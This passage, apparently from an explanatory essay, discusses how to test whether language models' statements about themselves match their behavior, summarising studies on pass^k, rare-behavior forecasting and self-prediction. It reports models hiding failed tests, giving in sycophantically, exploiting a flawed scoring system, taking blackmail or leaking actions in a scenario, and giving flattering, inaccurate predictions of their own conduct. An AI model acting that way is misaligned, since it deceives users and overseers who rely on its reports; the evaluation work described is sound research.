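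A claim that a model never does something is much harder to confirm than to refute. If the engineer sees no hidden failures in 200 different situations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). If her 200 runs cover only 20 situations, the model could reliably hide failures in as many as 14 percent of all situations.

To test a claim that a model always does something, some researchers use pass^k, an estimate of the probability that the model succeeds in all of *k* runs. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its success rate is 80 percent, but its pass^8 is only 2.2 percent.

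This matches "always" better than an average does, but ten trials are too few to estimate it. One more success would have raised the figure to 20 percent, and two more to 100 percent. A model with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed eight times in a row about 17 percent of the time.

The number of uses matters too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query *i* produces a behavior with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is:

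1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A behavior with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each run has a 2 percent chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. Jones and colleagues therefore sample the same query many times to estimate small probabilities, then use the highest estimates to forecast the risk at a larger scale. Their forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so a mismatch in context could also make the forecasts inaccurate.

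At this scale, a literal "never" is likely to be false for almost any behavior a model can produce, so a single counterexample may show little more than a careless choice of words. The counterexample is still worth reporting, because a customer might have relied on the claim, but the engineer should also report how often the behavior occurs and how much harm it does.

### Rare acts that do serious harm

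An average that counts every omission equally can't distinguish a model that omits minor problems from one that omits serious ones, however many runs it includes. For example, two models might each disclose 99 percent of failed tests, but one leaves out a warning about a misaligned button while the other leaves out a failure that makes a payment program charge customers twice.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how often a model breaks a rule separately from how serious the violations are. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would obscure the catastrophic harm that a model may do 1 percent of the time while behaving safely the other 99 percent.

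Their safety score still multiplies frequency by severity and subtracts the product from 1. Minor violations have a severity of .25 and the worst ones a severity of 1, so a model that commits minor violations in 4 percent of tasks scores .99, the same as a model that commits the worst kind in 1 percent. For the engineer's purpose, frequency and severity are more useful separately than as a product. She should list the acts she considers serious before the test, then report each occurrence individually.

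### Which contradictions mismatch excuses

Mismatch is a good explanation for some gaps between words and actions, but it can also become an excuse for any of them, because every act has a context that the statement didn't mention. The engineer needs to know what the statement ruled out. She can describe the situation to several people without telling them what the model did, and ask what the statement implies about it. In her example, the answer depends on the wording:

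| Statement | What one hidden failure shows | What would contradict the statement |
|---|---|---|
| "I value honesty" | Little | A poor record across many kinds of honest behavior, or an act so serious that the judges had ruled it out |
| "I usually report failed tests" | Little | A rate below half over a representative set of situations |
| "I report 99 percent of failed tests" | Little | A rate below 99 percent by more than chance would explain |
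| "I never hide a failed test" | The statement is false | One confirmed case |

The first row concerns evaluative inconsistency, and the others concern literal inconsistency because their statements name the act. The exception for serious acts requires judgment. Most people would probably say that someone can value honesty and still tell a small lie, but not forge the safety tests for a hospital's equipment. If the judges draw that line before they know what happened, the engineer can't move it afterwards.

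She can then ask the matched question and see whether the contradiction remains. If the model predicts that it will disclose 60 percent of failures and discloses about that many, the conflict with "I value honesty" came from comparing a broad statement with a narrow act. She may still decide not to use the model, but it has described its behavior accurately. If it predicts 99 percent and discloses 60 percent over a wide range of situations, a mismatch between broad and narrow measures can no longer explain the gap.

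The same reasoning applies when someone defends the model by pointing to its circumstances. Suppose it hides failed tests only when the system prompt asks for quick results. Then "I usually report failed tests" can still be true despite the transcript, but "I never hide a failed test" is still false, because it covers hurried jobs too.

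## What studies of language models have found

Kocielnik and colleagues tested two of the engineer's precautions, which were to ask about the exact behavior and to ask in a separate conversation. Their 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B. They measured four behaviors:

- Risk-taking is how many of 32 cards a model turns over in each round of a game in which some cards carry penalties.
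- Sycophancy is how often a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after someone disagrees.
- Honesty is how well a model judges and revises its confidence in its answers to factual questions.
- Implicit bias is how strongly a model pairs social groups with stereotypes in a sorting test.

"Honesty" is a generous name for the third, since a model could revise its confidence sensibly and still hide a failed test.

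The matched questions follow Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, in which a person's intention depends on their attitude toward the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The models also answered a standard 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five, broad personality traits such as conscientiousness and openness.

Each set of matched questions had two contrasting versions. For sycophancy, one version asked about relying on independent judgment and the other about deferring when uncertain. The researchers scored behavior by how well it fit the version in question. Each model answered both versions under every setting or persona, and the average correlations within a model were:

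| Behavior | Matched question | Settings vary, same conversation | Settings vary, separate conversations | Personas vary, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

Excluding implicit bias, the same-conversation correlations for the other three behaviors averaged .40. The best Big Five trait reached only .06 or .07 for those behaviors, a contrast much like the one Kraus found in people. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty mostly remained, but the one for sycophancy disappeared.

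### A questionnaire that changes the behavior

The correlation for sycophancy disappeared because the questionnaire had been changing the behavior. Without it, models gave in 55 percent of the time. After questions about independent judgment they almost never gave in, and even after questions about deferring they gave in only 43 percent of the time. A company that always gave its model the questionnaire first could conclude that it had no problem with sycophancy when its users were still encountering it.

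The Big Five questionnaire also affected behavior, although it has no questions about giving in or playing cards. After answering it, models gave in 17 percent of the time and turned over 13.2 cards per round instead of 8.9. Answering the broad questions therefore changed behavior that the answers could not predict.

Kocielnik and colleagues compare their correlations with those from studies of human intentions, but the two measure different things. In the human studies, everyone answers the same question, and people with stronger intentions tend to act on them more. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, most of the correlation for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias comes from the difference between the two versions of the questions. The plotted points for these behaviors form two separate clouds, one for each version, instead of a continuous slope.

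When the data form two clusters of points, a small difference in behavior can produce a large correlation. Suppose a model always rates independent judgment 6 and deferring 3, but gives in 55 percent of the time in separate conversations. Its behavior then fits independent judgment 45 percent of the time and deferring 55 percent, so the correlation between ratings and behavior is −1. If it gave in 45 percent of the time, the correlation would be +1. Real ratings vary more, but the sign can still depend on which side of 50 percent the behavior falls.

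The researchers also ran a check that avoids this problem, testing whether a bigger shift in stated intention between the two versions went with a bigger shift in behavior. The two shifts were correlated for risk-taking (.46) but not for sycophancy (−.02). Risk-taking therefore provides the best evidence that a model's answers can track its behavior by degrees, even though it has the weakest same-conversation correlation in the table. However, this check used the shared conversation, where the questionnaire may have caused both shifts.

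Kocielnik and colleagues expected the negative correlations for implicit bias, in which stronger intentions to be fair went with more biased behavior, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But there is a simpler explanation, based on how the models responded to the two versions. Their answers differed greatly between the version about sorting without bias and the one about sorting quickly and intuitively, but their behavior hardly differed, and most models gave strongly stereotyped responses to both. If the models endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly, the correlation would be negative even if a stronger intention never made any model more biased. In the check that compared shifts, the correlation was slightly positive (.16).

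### Settings, personas and models

Hardly any of the models had a correlation near the average of .53 for honesty in separate conversations. Three had correlations of .86, .95 and .97, while seven were at .15 or below. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined all four behaviors, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

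Giving the models 30 different personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower, made their answers more repeatable. A model's openness score for the same persona correlated .61 between two conversations, compared with .01 when only the settings varied. But the personas did not make the models' answers match their behavior more closely, and none of the nine models that had lost their correlation regained it. An assistant given a bold persona may therefore describe itself as bold on a questionnaire without acting more boldly.

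The correlation of .01 also weakens part of the case against the Big Five. If a model's openness score under one setting doesn't predict its score when the researcher repeats that setting, the differences between settings are random error and can't predict anything else. The personas gave openness a fairer test, but neither it nor the other traits predicted behavior in separate conversations.

Comparisons between models produced weaker evidence because there were only 11 models. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game, with a standardized slope of .63. But this was one of eight pairings of a trait with a behavior, and the only other significant result was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

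The matched questions could not settle the matter either, because each model's average combined its answers to two contrasting versions. A model that agrees with both "I will use my own judgment" and "I will defer" gets a high average, which mainly measures how readily it agrees with statements. These results therefore give little support to the researchers' suggestion that self-reports can help people choose between models. The researchers also attribute the remaining correlation for honesty to differences between models. However, they calculated that correlation within each model, and their between-model estimate for separate conversations is −.07.

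### In how many of 100 situations?

Blandfort and Pawar asked models for rates instead of ratings. Their nine tests covered behaviors such as discrimination, sycophancy, lying under pressure and blackmail. They ran the tests on 12 model versions from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without extra reasoning.

For each situation in a test, such as a school subject, they asked the model, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action. They also asked their control question about AI in general, and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the behavior of the model in question. The average correlations across situations were:

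| What the question included | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 |
| The exact test items | .24 | .28 | .35 |

Showing a model the exact items improved its predictions, as the principle of compatibility would suggest. But its answers about AI in general were at least as accurate as its answers about itself. The average behavior of the other models in each situation predicted a model's behavior better than either kind of answer, with a correlation of .53.

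Blandfort and Pawar call models' self-descriptions "generic" because they contain some truth but describe AI assistants at large about as well as they describe the model that gives them. When models saw the exact items, their answers correlated .27 with their own behavior and .25 with the behavior of other models. Models also made no better use of their own records than a separate model did. When a model was given its own results in other situations, its predictions correlated .19 with its behavior, while a separate model's predictions from the same record correlated .28 with that behavior.

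When models all behave alike, it is unsurprising that they give generic answers about their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to the individual model. It was about 4 percent on a knowledge test, since the same subjects are hard for most models, and about 97 percent on a test in which an airline's customer service agent could break company rules. Although far more of the variation was model-specific in the airline test, models' answers about themselves correlated only .11 with their behavior, even when they saw the test items.

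That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the airline test had only seven situations to correlate and the question showed only the start of what could become a long conversation. A model may have had to guess what the customer would do before it could predict its own response. These limits make self-knowledge hardest to judge in the airline test, which is one of the tests where it would be most useful.

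The answers were also partly specific to each model. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behavior of the other models, answers based on the exact items still had a correlation of .12 with the model's behavior (95 percent confidence interval .05 to .20). This remaining correlation came mainly from the tests of discrimination and sycophancy. It may reflect slight self-knowledge, but a model could also predict its behavior this well by reading the items in a way that the other models' average behavior doesn't reflect.

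Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the most advanced models' self-descriptions were .02 more accurate than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −.12 to .17.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. Gemma became better at predicting how a question's wording affected its yes-or-no answers, with the correlation rising from .76 to about .95. But the training also changed the behavior, so a trained model's predictions may partly describe its behavior before training, which is a mismatch in time. The improvement did not spread widely to other kinds of behavior.

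### Wording and the answer "zero"

Many models answered that they would never show the behavior they were asked about. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give up a correct answer under pressure 0 percent of the time in every school subject. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to get more realistic answers.

Researchers asked the self-report question with and without an honesty prompt, which told the model to say how it would really act instead of what the questioner might want to hear. They kept the better version for each test. Choosing the better version for each model and test in hindsight would have raised the smaller models' average correlation by only .07, so neither version could have made the self-reports predict behavior well.

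They also asked which of two conflicting values a model would put first. They gave the particulars of each situation in the concrete wording and asked for a percentage "across the full range of such situations" in the aggregate wording. The concrete wording predicted better wherever the two could differ, but the average correlation was only .09 even with the best wording for each test.

Explaining exactly how the test measured behavior did not help, and in some cases it produced more denials. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would exploit a flawed scoring system 75 percent of the time. When told that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0 percent.

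In an experiment with six smaller models that changed only the subject of the question, 72 percent of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of the answers about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar think "would you" prompts a model to state a policy ("I would not"), while a question about other systems prompts it to estimate a frequency. Survey researchers face a similar problem when they ask people to predict their behavior and they state their intentions instead.

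The models' answers about themselves were also too flattering. On tests of harmful behavior, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general when they were given only a description, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. On the knowledge test, where higher is better, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI in general.

### How much of the gap is mismatch?

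Across all nine tests, models with only a description predicted rates that were 19 points too low on average, compared with 9 points too low for models with the exact items. Much of this apparent improvement came from errors in opposite directions canceling out, so it does not show that a poor match had caused half of the problem. The average size of the errors, regardless of direction, fell only from 25 to 23 points. For lying under pressure, predictions went from 34 points too low to 15 points too high, while for exploiting the scoring system they went from 2 points too low to 21 points too low.

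The test of blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die is the clearest case of literal inconsistency. Blandfort and Pawar gave the models the entire scenario, including every email, and most of the predictions were still 0. Seven of the 12 model versions sometimes took the harmful action, and their predictions were 33 points too low on average. A mismatch can't explain this gap, because the models had the same material for predicting as for acting. The other five never took the harmful action. If they all correctly predicted zero, the average shortfall across the 12 would be about 19 points.

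Studies that match questions and behavior more loosely are harder to interpret. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) found that models gave coherent answers to personality questionnaires, but these answers failed to predict the models' choices in behavioral tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include Han, later used the same family of tasks. They write that the earlier study relied on broad traits and measured them in separate conversations from the behavior.

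The later results suggest that a mismatch between question and behavior could explain much of that failure for honesty, but little or none of it for risk-taking and sycophancy. In separate conversations, Big Five traits had correlations of no more than about .07 with any of the behaviors. Replacing the trait questions with matched ones raised the correlation to .53 for honesty, though mostly in three models. With matched questions, the correlation was only .12 for risk-taking and −.07 for sycophancy. These are rough estimates because the matched questions came in two versions and the trait questions did not.

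The later study also did not test whether a broad trait would predict a total across different kinds of behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues added up results from many rounds of the card game and many moral dilemmas, but correlated the traits with each kind of behavior separately. A model's conscientiousness score might be a poor predictor of its confidence ratings and still predict how carefully it works across dozens of different jobs. To test this, researchers would need to record the model's work on those jobs.

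The mismatch between general principles and detailed scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* could explain all, some or none of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior. Agreement between answers and behavior can also be misleading. Blandfort and Pawar note that earlier studies, including those in which stated values did predict behavior, did not compare their results with what a generic description of an AI assistant would predict.

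### Adding up 366,120 forced choices

The largest of these studies relies on aggregation instead of matching. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, collected 366,120 responses from eight models, which chose between values, such as security and self-direction, between kinds of evidence, or between sources of information. For the choices between values, Lee crossed all 45 pairs of ten values with seven professional fields, three levels of severity and three time frames, which gave 2,835 conditions. Each model responded to five variants of each condition.

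Lee's Paired Consistency Score is the share of conditions in which all five choices agree. It ranged from 57.4 to 69.2 percent across models. A model that chose at random would score 6.25 percent, so the models had real preferences, but at least one variant changed the result in 30.8 to 42.6 percent of conditions, depending on the model.

Lee also measures majority agreement, which counts a condition as consistent if at least three of the five choices match. Because every choice has only two options, A and B, any five valid responses must include at least three that match. Majority agreement is therefore 100 percent for every model, even one that chooses at random, so it provides no information about consistency.

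Full agreement is more informative, but very different patterns can produce the same rate. A model would score about 57 percent if it had a favorite option in every condition and chose it 89.5 percent of the time. It would score the same if it gave the same answer every time in 55 percent of conditions and chose at random in the rest, in which case a user could rely on it completely for some questions and not at all for others. The number of three-to-two splits would distinguish the two cases, since they would make up about 9 percent of conditions in the first and 28 percent in the second.

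When Lee repeated some of the prompts three to four weeks later, models made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6 percent of the time. Lee concludes that the inconsistency comes mainly from differences between the variants rather than from chance. This is probably right, but comparing the two sets of percentages exaggerates the difference, because one measures how often five choices all agree and the other how often two do. If all five choices agree in 57.4 percent of conditions, any two agree 74 to 83 percent of the time on average. For the most consistent model, the range is 82 to 88 percent. Lee also set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the chance variation that a retest would detect.

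Unusually, Lee gave the models only the conditions and had them write the dilemmas themselves, to avoid stories that favored one side. This makes their choices harder to interpret, because a model could write a dilemma in which security is obviously at stake and then choose security. Its choice would reflect the kind of story it tends to write as well as its preferences. Researchers could separate the two by having each model also choose in dilemmas that other models wrote.

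Adding up the choices gives each value a win rate, the percentage of its pairings in which the model chose it. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism (concern for all people and for nature) in 92.2 percent of its pairings and power in 5.3 percent. Each win rate is based on up to 2,835 choices, so the confidence intervals are narrow, typically within 1.5 percentage points either way.

We cannot use those intervals to predict what the model would do in a new field, such as farming or journalism. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose hedonism, or pleasure, in 28.2 percent of pairings overall, but in 49.4 percent of those about healthcare and 17.7 percent about defense.

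The total is also narrow because all 366,120 responses are choices between two options in an imagined case. Lee showed that models make these choices fairly consistently, but did not compare them with what the same models do when they edit code or advise a patient. A study making that comparison could use the win rates as its attitude measure, but the researcher would still have to collect the record of behavior.
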